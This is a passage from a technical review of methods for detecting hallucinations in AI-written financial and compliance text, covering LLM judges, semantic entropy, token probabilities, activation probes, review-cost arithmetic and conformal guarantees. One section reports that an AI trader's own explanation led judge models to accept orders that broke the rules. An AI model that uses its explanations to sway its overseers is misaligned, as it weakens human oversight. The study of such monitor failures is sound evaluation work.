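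The paper gives no false positive rate for the improved judge, but its other figures allow an estimate. The judge assigned an error type to 3,509 answers. That count and the judge's accuracy imply that it caught about 96% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 4% to 8% of the faithful answers. At these rates, if 0.5% of answers were hallucinations, only about 5% to 10% of the flags would be correct.

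The 431 faithful answers may also differ from the correct answers an assistant normally gives, because they all came from failed attempts to write a hallucination.

The improved judge identified the right type of error for only 56.1% of the hallucinations. It labelled 1,072 answers as unsupported inferences, and 336 of those labels were correct. Reviewers should therefore treat the label as a hint and check the whole answer, or they may look for a wrong number when the problem is the reasoning.

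### Judges misled by structured data

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it receives facts in a structured form alongside the text. Qwen3-235B wrote the 755 questions and answers in their benchmark, FinReflectKG-HalluBench, which covers the annual reports of 57 large US companies. The same model had also turned the reports into triplets, short records that link a subject to a value or another entity. One, for example, records that Procter & Gamble forecast 4% for the 2024 financial year. Nobody checked the triplets by hand, and some were wrong.

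Human reviewers labelled 242 of the answers as hallucinations. The detectors then checked every answer twice, once with only the report text and once with the triplets added.

| Detector | AUROC, text only | AUROC, text and triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Vectara's detector | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Similarity between answer and source | 0.65 | 0.64 |
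| DeBERTa-v3 entailment model | 0.57 | 0.54 |

With the triplets, both judges did little better than chance (0.5). Adding them corrected 20 of Qwen's verdicts but made 93 correct ones wrong. Qwen was judging its own answers, but GPT-OSS-120B did almost as badly, so bias towards its own answers can't be the main cause of the poor results.

Kumar and colleagues found that the judges tended to follow a triplet even when the text contradicted it. Many of the wrong triplets had the wrong period. Qwen had also used triplets to write the answers, so one wrong triplet could produce a wrong answer and then appear to confirm it. The same could happen when the validation agent in Co-Investigator AI checks SAR drafts.

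DeBERTa's performance dropped little with triplets because it was already poor without them. Without triplets, it labelled 98% of the answers as supported and caught only 13 of the 242 hallucinations. The test was difficult for DeBERTa because the premise was a long passage and the hypothesis included the question as well as the answer.

The published F1 scores make all the detectors look much better because they measure how well each detector identifies supported answers, rather than unsupported ones. Qwen scored 0.86 without triplets and 0.82 with them, but labeling every answer as supported would have scored 0.81.

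### Does the writer's explanation sway the judge?

Models often explain their work, and a firm may pass the explanation on to the judge. Luo and colleagues tested how this affects the judge, using 256 orders from an artificial stock market in which DeepSeek V4 Pro acted as the trader. Software had checked each order against the market's rules and the trader's holdings, accepting half and rejecting half. Four newer models then judged whether each order was acceptable.

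The table shows how often the judges accepted an order that the software had rejected. All the judges received the rules, the account's state and the order. In the middle column, they also received the trader's reasoning and its statement about compliance. In the last column, the prompt also told them to check the order against specific facts, such as available cash, shares held and price limits.

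| Judge | Rules and order | With the trader's explanation | With explanation and instructions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

The explanation raised Claude Fable's wrong acceptances from 8 to 19 of 128, even though the prompt told it not to treat the trader's reasoning as authoritative. The instructions to check reduced them to 2. Claude Fable never rejected an acceptable order in these conditions, so it hadn't simply become stricter. For the other three models, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

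A compliance team could reasonably list the facts to check in the judge's prompt and leave out the writer's explanation. Luo and colleagues didn't test the checking instructions without the explanation, so it is unclear whether that combination would do even better.

The judges made mistakes only on orders that exceeded the trader's cash or holdings, or broke a limit on borrowing. None of them wrongly accepted an order that broke a price limit or a ban on reselling shares the same day. Software can check cash, holdings and borrowing exactly, so a firm has no reason to leave those checks to a language model. The firm should also make the software's decision final, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted 14% of the rejected orders when the prompt included that decision. The other three models accepted 1% or fewer.

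### The newest models

No published study appears to have tested late-2026 frontier models as judges of whether a source supports financial prose. ReguSim comes closest. Luo and colleagues ran it in September and October 2026 with models such as GPT-6 Astra, but its judges assessed orders and trades. A review of hallucination benchmarks by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found a severe shortage of tests with long sources in any field.

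More is known about how often newer models hallucinate than about how well they detect hallucinations. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 2.3% of its answers about financial texts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.08%. If GPT-5 had the same recall and false positive rate on those answers as on the Korean test, about 14% of its flags on GPT-5.2's answers would be correct, and fewer than 1% of its flags on Gemini's.

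## What can be detected when there is no source to check against?

A compliance officer may ask a model a question without attaching any documents, or the search may miss the rule that governs the case. An entailment model then has no premise to check the answer against. A detector can still test whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, and it can use the probability the model gave each word and the model's internal activations as it wrote the answer.

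Tests of these signals usually count wrong answers, because nobody can check whether a source supports an answer when there is no source. A true statement therefore counts as correct even if nobody can trace it. In several of the tests below, the model had documents but the detector didn't use them.

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. But the survey *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a test on short factual questions in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy.

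### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, with some randomness in word choice, and grouped them by meaning using an entailment model or a general language model. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "Keep the records for five years" and "The retention period is five years" do.

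Suppose a model answers ten times how long a firm must keep recordings of client calls. Seven answers give five years, two give seven years and one gives six months. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

For ten answers, semantic entropy ranges from zero (−1 × ln 1) when they all have the same meaning to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

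The result depends on how the method groups the sampled answers. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998. One of the sampled answers gave only the year, so the method put it in a separate group and wrongly flagged the correct answer. The missing day hardly matters there, but it would matter a lot in an answer about a filing deadline.

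Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions disagreed.

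### When the model repeats its mistake

The entropy is also zero if all ten answers are wrong in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change from one run to the next, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help with errors a model has learned from its training data.

Outdated rules are likely to cause this kind of error. If a regulator cut a deadline from 30 days to 15 after the model's training ended, all ten answers will probably give 30 days.

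In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers per question and separated errors that appeared every time from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors, depending on the model and dataset, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rank errors as less suspect than correct answers. This can happen because repeated errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary.

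Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. If the same is true of today's much stronger models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors.

A second model may help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. However, if a deadline has changed since last year, two models that learned last year's rulebook would probably both give the old one.

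### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer, so they don't require any extra samples. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about how long to keep records. Nine tokens have a probability of 0.99, but the number of years, "seven", has only 0.4. A common score is the average log-probability:

(9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.4) / 10 = −0.10

This is equivalent to a probability of 0.90 for every token, so the sentence looks fairly safe. A correct sentence with unusual wording, in which every token has a probability of 0.85, would look worse. The lowest token probability is more informative here, since it is 0.4 in the first sentence and 0.85 in the second. Token probabilities can be similarly uneven in real text. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) shows an answer by Qwen3.5-9B in which uncertainty is close to zero at most tokens and jumps at a few.

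Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the meaning with uncertainty about the phrasing, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out, so a low probability doesn't always mean that the model is unsure of the facts. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), training a raw model to be an assistant makes its token probabilities a much worse guide to accuracy, so a high probability isn't reassuring either.

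A related signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is correct.

Some companies don't let customers see token probabilities. A firm can calculate them with a separate open model, but Pesaranghader and Li warn that these probabilities measure that model's uncertainty about the text.

### Thirteen methods at BNY

Pawar and colleagues compared thirteen methods on seven datasets, using answers from four models. The methods include several versions of semantic entropy, a token score called TopK, and classifiers that combine both kinds of signal. TopK adds the average uncertainty among the most likely tokens to the variation in confidence between ten sampled answers.

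The table gives AUROC on two of the datasets. One has about 200 finance and law questions that the models answered from memory. The other has summaries of invented financial texts containing deliberately similar names and figures. The graded version of semantic entropy uses the degree of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups.

| Model that wrote the answers | Questions: standard entropy | Questions: TopK | Summaries: standard entropy | Summaries: graded entropy | Summaries: TopK |
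|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.504 | 0.468 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.523 | 0.767 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.515 | 0.584 | 0.487 | 0.306 | 0.416 |

Standard semantic entropy was no better than guessing on either dataset. On the summaries, all ten samples fell into a single group in 99% of hallucinated cases, so the entropy was zero.

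This doesn't prove that the models repeated the same error 99% of the time. Pawar and colleagues grouped summaries whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, had a similarity of at least 0.90. Two long summaries that differ in one figure could easily score that high. Two-way entailment should separate them if the entailment model detects the difference. The same weakness may affect the finance and law questions. In one of them, the hallucinated answer differs from the correct one, 15 December 2022, only in the year.

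The graded version scored 0.750 with GPT-5.4, which suggests that the summaries did differ in useful ways. But it scored close to chance with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, and far below chance with Llama, meaning that hallucinated summaries usually varied less than correct ones. TopK was also unstable. When Pawar and colleagues generated a new set of answers with GPT-4.1-mini, TopK's score on the summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31, reversing its ranking. A bank couldn't rely on a detector that does this when the same model repeats the task.

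Raising the permitted false positive rate from 5% to 15% caught substantially more hallucinations on the finance and law questions but made little difference on the summaries.

The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 decided which summaries contained hallucinations. Some of the poor results could therefore be GPT-4.1's mistakes.

Pawar and colleagues' test on regulatory filings is too small to settle much. It has 30 sets of five questions about US guidance on model risk, a bank's annual report and the EU's AI Act. The last question in each set can't be answered from the document. For example, one is about total revenue in 2003, but the report covers 2023. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, TopK scored 0.705, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.90, which is too wide to show whether the method is useless or excellent.

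Across all the datasets, the most dependable method was a classifier trained on both kinds of signal. It came within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of 26 comparisons. But it needs labelled hallucinations from the same task, and even this classifier did poorly on the financial summaries.

### The claim of a 92% cut

Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, claims to cut the hallucination rate by 92%. The method, ECLIPSE, does need a source. It compares how probable an answer is with and without the evidence:

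lift = ln P(answer | question, evidence) − ln P(answer | question)

If the evidence supports an answer, providing the evidence should make the answer more probable. A logistic regression combines this increase in probability, called the lift, with semantic entropy and several other features.

Singha took 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls, each with a correct answer, and made a false version of every answer, so half of the 200 answers were hallucinations. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the probabilities. If a firm accepted only the 60 answers that ECLIPSE rated safest, about two (3.3%) would be hallucinations. If it chose 60 by semantic entropy alone, about 26 (43.3%) would be. The ECLIPSE rate is 92% lower, but the firm has to reject 70% of all answers to get it. If the firm accepted 180 answers instead, 80 of them would be hallucinations, and no detector could do better because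 rejecting 20 answers can remove at most 20 of the 100 hallucinations.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 in this test, no better than chance. This is expected because it is calculated from new answers sampled for the question, so the correct and false answers to the same question should have about the same entropy.

ECLIPSE's own AUROC was 0.89, but the false answers were probably easy to detect. Singha made them by changing numbers by 10% to 50%, swapping names, reversing statements such as "revenue increased" and adding invented facts. GPT-3.5 didn't write these errors and, given the evidence, may well have assigned many of them a low probability. In ordinary use, a hallucination is text that the model assigned a high enough probability to generate. Singha also acknowledges a similarity between the procedure that created the false answers and one of the features, which penalises contradictions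 with the evidence.

At its chosen threshold, ECLIPSE detected 93% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 22% of the correct answers. If 0.5% of answers were hallucinations, about 2% of the answers it flagged would be hallucinations.

### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these activations whether an answer is correct.

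Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes on answers to questions about company filings. The probe averages the activations over all the tokens of the answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. If h is that average, the probe computes:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

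Wang used questions about annual reports from two datasets, with about 6,100 from FinQA, which mostly require a calculation, and 1,138 from TAT-QA. Each model answered every question once. To measure confidence, Wang then sampled eight more answers to every question the model got wrong and to some it got right. An answer counted as confident if all eight samples agreed with it.

| Model | FinQA answers correct | Answers with unanimous samples | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC on unanimous answers, best output signal | AUROC on unanimous answers, probe |
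|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 72% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Between 15% and 23% of unanimous answers were wrong, and semantic entropy would give all of these a score of about zero. The output signals in the table, token probabilities and P(True), also did poorly. Across both datasets, the best output signal scored 0.55 to 0.63 on unanimous answers, while the probe scored 0.68 to 0.77. The probe's advantage is clear on FinQA but uncertain on TAT-QA, where each model gave only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers.

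Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which contains no knowledge of finance. It reached 0.63 on a pilot set by using surface features of the text. Because a probe can beat chance this way, chance is the wrong baseline, and the probe's 0.70 for Llama is less impressive than it looks.

A probe given only the question and the filing, before the model had written anything, scored 0.70 to 0.73 on unanimous FinQA answers. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be the difficulty of the question. That helps reviewers decide which answers to check, but not find what is wrong with them.

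The probe's lead was largest on answers with the wrong sign and answers with the right inputs but the wrong result. Recalculation can also catch many of these errors. The lead was smaller when the model left out a figure it needed, for example because it read the wrong line or period.

### Why probes fail on new data

When Wang trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe usually did worse than the output signals, which need no training. The questions in both datasets are about figures from company filings, so moving from filings to a rulebook could easily cause a larger drop. Wang tested only numerical answers. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes could fail even when moved from one collection of exam questions to another.

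One likely reason is that probes learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, as they do in PHANTOM, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and having the probe predict whether that word was right. Each word followed correct and incorrect answers equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the word alone indicated whether the word was right.

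The new probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on two other datasets. AUROC was 0.57 to 0.74, and the new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. Their performance was still weak, and the three models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

Probes scored much higher in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), reaching 0.904 to 1.000 on general benchmarks. They were tested on different parts of the benchmarks they were trained on, so any shortcut in the training data could also have worked in the test.

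Probes also need access to the model's activations, which a bank doesn't have if it uses a commercial model over the internet. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a second, open model reads the text, and the probe uses that model's activations instead. The probe's AUROC on RAGTruth averaged 0.859 across the three tasks. RAGTruth includes sources, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method works without them.

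The approach might still help with repeated errors. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the model that wrote the answer with a probe on another model. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions, this raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Errors caught at each review budget

Wang also ranked the FinQA answers from most to least suspect and calculated how many of the wrong ones a reviewer would find by checking only the top of the list. The last column counts only the wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed.

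| Model | Ranking method | Errors caught, 10% reviewed | Errors caught, 20% reviewed | Errors caught, 30% reviewed | Unanimous errors caught, 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Output signals combined | 22% | 38% | 51% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 27% | 45% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Output signals combined | 22% | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 22% | 38% | 51% | 26% |
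| Gemma-2-9B | Output signals combined | 21% | 38% | 53% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Probe | 26% | 44% | 58% | 33% |

Reviewing a random 10%, 20% or 30% of answers would, on average, catch the same percentage of the errors. With Llama, the probe and the output signals caught the same share of errors overall, but the probe caught more than twice as many of the unanimous errors.

Even the best ranking leaves many errors in the unreviewed answers. About 30% of Qwen's answers were wrong. If reviewers checked the 20% that the probe rated most suspect, about two thirds of the answers they read would be wrong, but about a fifth of the answers they didn't read would also be wrong.

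These models made far more errors than current frontier models are likely to make on such questions. Of the most suspect 5% of Qwen's unanimous answers, 79% were wrong. If only 0.5% of all the unanimous answers had been wrong, the same recall and false positive rate would mean that only about 6% of the flagged answers were wrong, so reviewers would have to check far more answers to find each error.

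## How much human review does a detector save?

Suppose a bank has 10,000 generated claims to check and 3.9% of them are wrong, the rate of factual errors in the American Express study. Its detector has 90% recall and a 6% false positive rate, and a reviewer needs five minutes per claim. The detector flags 351 of the 390 wrong claims and misses 39. It also flags 577 of the 9,610 correct ones. Checking the 928 flagged claims takes 77 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

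The same calculation works for any prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here that is 0.0351 / (0.0351 + 0.0577), or 38%. The ratio of real flags to false ones is easier to work out in one's head:

real flags / false flags = π / (1 − π) × R / F

With 90% recall (R) and a 6% false positive rate (F), R / F is 15. The check therefore raises the ratio of wrong to correct claims from about 1 in 25 before the check to about 15 wrong claims for every 25 correct ones among those it flags.

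| Claims that are wrong | Flags | Real errors flagged | Errors missed | Precision | Hours of review | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 928 | 351 | 39 | 38% | 77 | 13 |
| 1% | 684 | 90 | 10 | 13% | 57 | 38 |
| 0.5% | 642 | 45 | 5 | 7% | 54 | 71 |
| 0.1% | 608 | 9 | 1 | 1.5% | 51 | 338 |

A writing model that makes 39 times fewer errors cuts review time by only a third, because most of the remaining work is checking false alarms. To save more time, the bank needs a lower false positive rate or quicker checks. In FinGround's pilot, a citation to the exact table cell let analysts check a claim in seconds. At 30 seconds per claim, the bank could check all 10,000 claims in 83 hours, about as long as it takes to check only the flagged claims at five minutes each.

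These figures assume that the reviewer corrects every real error the detector flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of them and also tests 60% and 100%. At 80%, the bank's reviewer would correct 281 errors and 109 would remain, nearly three times as many as the detector missed.

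They also assume that the reviewer skips everything the detector passed. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested flags with three clinicians in 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. The flags brought more missing content to the clinicians' attention, raising the share of omissions that they or the software found from 50% to 79%. But the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. The study is small, but a compliance officer who has to sign a whole report will probably read all of it too, so the detector may improve the review without shortening it.

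### From claims to whole reports

If the detector's errors are independent, the probability that it passes all 30 claims in a faultless 30-claim report is 0.94³⁰, or 16%, so 84% of such reports receive at least one flag.

If 3.9% of claims are wrong, the detector flags only 9% of claims, but about 95% of reports contain at least one flag. A bank that rereads every flagged report in full therefore saves only about 5% of the work. For 90% of faultless reports to have no flags, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.35%.

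Bedi and colleagues compared rejecting whole summaries with flagging individual sentences on five kinds of medical text. To meet the same limit on missed hallucinations, they had to reject 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without any hallucination, or flag 8% to 24% of the sentences.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain reports. Hedged wording caused about half of FinGround's false alarms, and some reports contain far more hedging than others. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% in half of the faultless reports and 11% in the other half. The average rate is still 6%, but the share of faultless reports with at least one flag falls from 84% to about 61%. If all the claims in a faultless report always received the same verdict, that share would fall to 6%.

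Faultless reports average 1.8 false alarms each in all these cases, so clustering saves time for a bank that rereads whole reports but makes no difference to one that checks individual claims.

Real errors also cluster. If a model reads the wrong column of a table, it may get five claims wrong at once. The reviewer can find all five if the detector flags any one of them. But a detector that can't tell the columns apart will probably miss all five.

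### When is a claim worth reviewing?

Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, L the loss if the error gets through, q the reviewer's chance of catching it and c the cost of the review. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × q × L, so it pays for itself when:

p > c / (qL)

Suppose a review costs $5 (five minutes at $60 an hour), an error costs $2,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.3%. The table applies the rule to the detector above, with the same review cost and catch rate.

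| Claims that are wrong | Chance that a flagged claim is wrong | Loss that justifies reviewing flagged claims | Chance that a passed claim is wrong | Loss that justifies reviewing passed claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 38% | $17 | 0.43% | $1,450 |
| 1% | 13% | $48 | 0.11% | $5,800 |
| 0.5% | 7% | $89 | 0.05% | $11,700 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | $420 | 0.01% | $59,000 |

If each missed error loses the bank $2,000 and 3.9% of claims are wrong, the bank should review every claim. About one in 230 of the claims the detector passes is wrong, so reviewing a passed claim costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $6.88. Reviewing only the flagged claims would save 756 hours, but the missed errors would cost more than those hours. If only 1% of claims are wrong, the bank should review just the flagged ones. At a loss of $2,000 per error, flagged claims are worth reviewing even if only 1.5% of them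 are wrong.

The result for passed claims depends on the reviewer staying alert. If the reviewer catches fewer than 58% of the errors in those claims, reviewing them costs more than it saves at $2,000.

The cost of an error also varies from claim to claim. Review is worth paying for when a claim has at least a 12.5% chance of being wrong if the error would cost $50, but at least a 0.0125% chance if it would cost $50,000. A single threshold for a whole report will therefore send too many trivial claims to reviewers and too few important ones.

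Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use a similar formula to rank answers, but they replace the reviewer's chance of catching an error with how easy the error is to correct:

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But the available evidence was enough to correct 102 of the errors selected by review value, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

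| Planted error | Assumed ease of correction | Share reviewed when ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 93% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 22% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 38% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 0% |

Ease of correction would be a poor factor for ranking compliance text for review. A dropped qualifier distorts the scope of a rule, and no distorted-scope errors reached a reviewer under this ranking. Weighted by severity, the unreviewed errors were worse than under the simpler ranking. Park and colleagues give credit only when the evidence determines the correction, but a compliance officer can also delete a doubtful sentence or ask a lawyer. The chance of catching an error therefore seems a better factor.

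### Can a detector estimate a probability of 0.3%?

The rule depends on the actual probability that a claim is wrong, so the detector has to be calibrated. If it assigns each of 1,000 claims a 0.3% chance of being wrong, about three of them should be wrong.

The usual test is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) computes by sorting verdicts into ten bins by confidence:

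ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

A low ECE does not guarantee that a detector's probabilities are accurate enough for the rule. Suppose a detector gives every claim a 0.3% chance of being wrong, but 3% of the claims are actually wrong. The ECE is 0.027, which looks excellent. But the bank would value each review at $4.80 instead of its true value of $48, and would skip it.

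Most detectors don't come close even to that. In *HalluScan*, the entailment model had an ECE of 0.368. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083, but its AUROC was only 0.527, so it ranked the texts barely better than chance. Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector that gave every claim in the opening example a 3.9% chance of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a reviewer decide which claims to check first.

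In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether academic citations are genuine, the confidence scores of two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also of almost no use for deciding which flags to review first.

Calibrating a detector this finely also takes many labelled claims. To measure an error rate of 0.3% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a bank needs about 12,000 labelled claims with similar scores. Labelling them at five minutes each takes 1,000 hours, longer than checking the original 10,000 claims.

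Showing that the error rate among passed claims is below the threshold takes less time. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen passed claims and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. This review takes 83 hours. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the sample will contain at least one error 63% of the time, and the bank will need a larger sample.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

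Conformal methods set the threshold from labelled examples, so they don't need calibrated probabilities. Bedi and colleagues limit the probability that a document contains any unflagged hallucination. If k of the n example documents contain one at a given threshold, the threshold is acceptable when:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted probability. With 350 examples and α at 15%, up to 51 documents may contain an unflagged hallucination. Among the acceptable thresholds, the method picks the one that flags the fewest sentences.

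In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries and GPT-5 labelled the hallucinations. On average, 6% to 13% of new documents contained an unflagged hallucination, depending on the kind of text, so the method met its target.

The amount of review depended heavily on the detector. The method flagged 8% to 24% of sentences with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 40% to 74% with a DeBERTa entailment model. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, was tested on two kinds of text and met the target on both only by flagging every sentence. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because a model from the same family supplied the labels.

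The guarantee is an average over all documents. Suppose 80% of a bank's documents are routine answers and 20% are SARs. If 5% of the answers and 55% of the SARs contain an unflagged hallucination, the average is 15%, so the bank meets its target even though the detector missed errors in more than half of the SARs. The bank can avoid this by calibrating on SARs separately, if it has enough labelled ones.

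A guarantee can also be met without detecting anything. If the writing model hallucinates in only 10% of documents, a detector that flags nothing satisfies a guarantee that at most 15% contain undetected hallucinations. As models improve, a bank has to lower this limit for the guarantee to keep requiring detection.

The labels matter too. When Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched the judge's own mistakes, the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% on one dataset, above the 15% target. A bank runs this risk if it uses one language model to label the examples and a related one to check new text.

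All of this fails if a different writing model, a new type of report or an amended rulebook changes the text. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, some entailment scores seemed to stay reliable after such a change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers. But filtering with those scores deleted many true claims, and the scores did not consistently stay reliable on answers by Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M. Adding too few false claims to the calibration examples didn't help enough. When false claims replaced a quarter of the new claims but only a tenth of the calibration claims, accuracy still fell far below the target.

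A bank can't tell from the formula alone that the text has changed. It can find out by regularly checking a random sample of the claims the detector passed, and it should check another sample after every change of model.

### What remains after a fixed amount of review

Selective methods accept the answers that look safest and send the others to a person. A bank can set how many answers it reviews and accept whatever error rate remains, or it can set the error rate and review as many answers as that requires, which may be nearly all of them.

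With a fixed budget, if the initial error rate is e and reviewing a share b of the answers catches a share k of the errors, the error rate in the rest is:

e(1 − k) / (1 − b)

The table shows this for Wang's probe on Qwen3-8B, a model that got 30.1% of its answers wrong. Reviewing 20% of the answers caught 45% of the errors, so about 21% of the unreviewed answers were still wrong.

| Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Unreviewed answers that are wrong | Unreviewed answers that are wrong, perfect ranking |
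|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| 20% | 45% | 21% | 13% |
| 30% | 58% | 18% | 0.1% |

The last column shows the best any detector could do. With 30.1% of answers wrong and only 20% reviewed, even a perfect ranking leaves one in eight unreviewed answers wrong. When few answers are reviewed, improving the model that writes them would therefore help more than improving the detector. When 30% are reviewed, most of the remaining errors are due to the detector's imperfect ranking.

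### Two-stage screening

A bank could use a sensitive detector that flags too many passages, then have a more accurate model recheck the flags before anyone reads them. The evidence for this approach comes from scientific peer review and medicine, so the error rates may differ for financial text.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for false statements about papers in 1,161 peer reviews from a machine learning conference. Two experts first read every review without seeing any detector's output and found hallucinations in 20 of them (1.7%).

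| Detector | Hallucinations found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on artificial errors | 20 of 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 of 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

The fine-tuned Qwen model reduced the number of reviews from 1,161 to 272 without missing a known hallucination. Lin and colleagues suggest that a person or a stronger model could judge the remaining 272, but they didn't test this. If Claude judged them and gave the same verdicts as before, the two models together would find 17 hallucinations, as many as Claude found alone, and Claude would do 77% fewer reviews.

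A person could find all 20 documents with errors by reading all 272. Someone who started with the 20 documents Claude flagged would quickly find 17 with errors, but would need about 250 more readings to find the other three. About 1.2% of those extra readings would find an error. That is above the 0.3% threshold for a $5 reading, but a reading may cost more than that because checking a whole document takes longer than checking a claim. At $50 a reading, the threshold is about 3%, and the bank should stop after reading the documents Claude flagged.

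These recall figures are rough because they are based on only 20 hallucinations. A detector with a true recall of 83% would still have a small chance of finding all 20.

A standard entailment model might not work as the first stage. On Lin and colleagues' artificial errors, one called True-NLI caught 52% of the hallucinated sentences, so the other 48% would never reach a second stage. Only 37% of its flags were correct.

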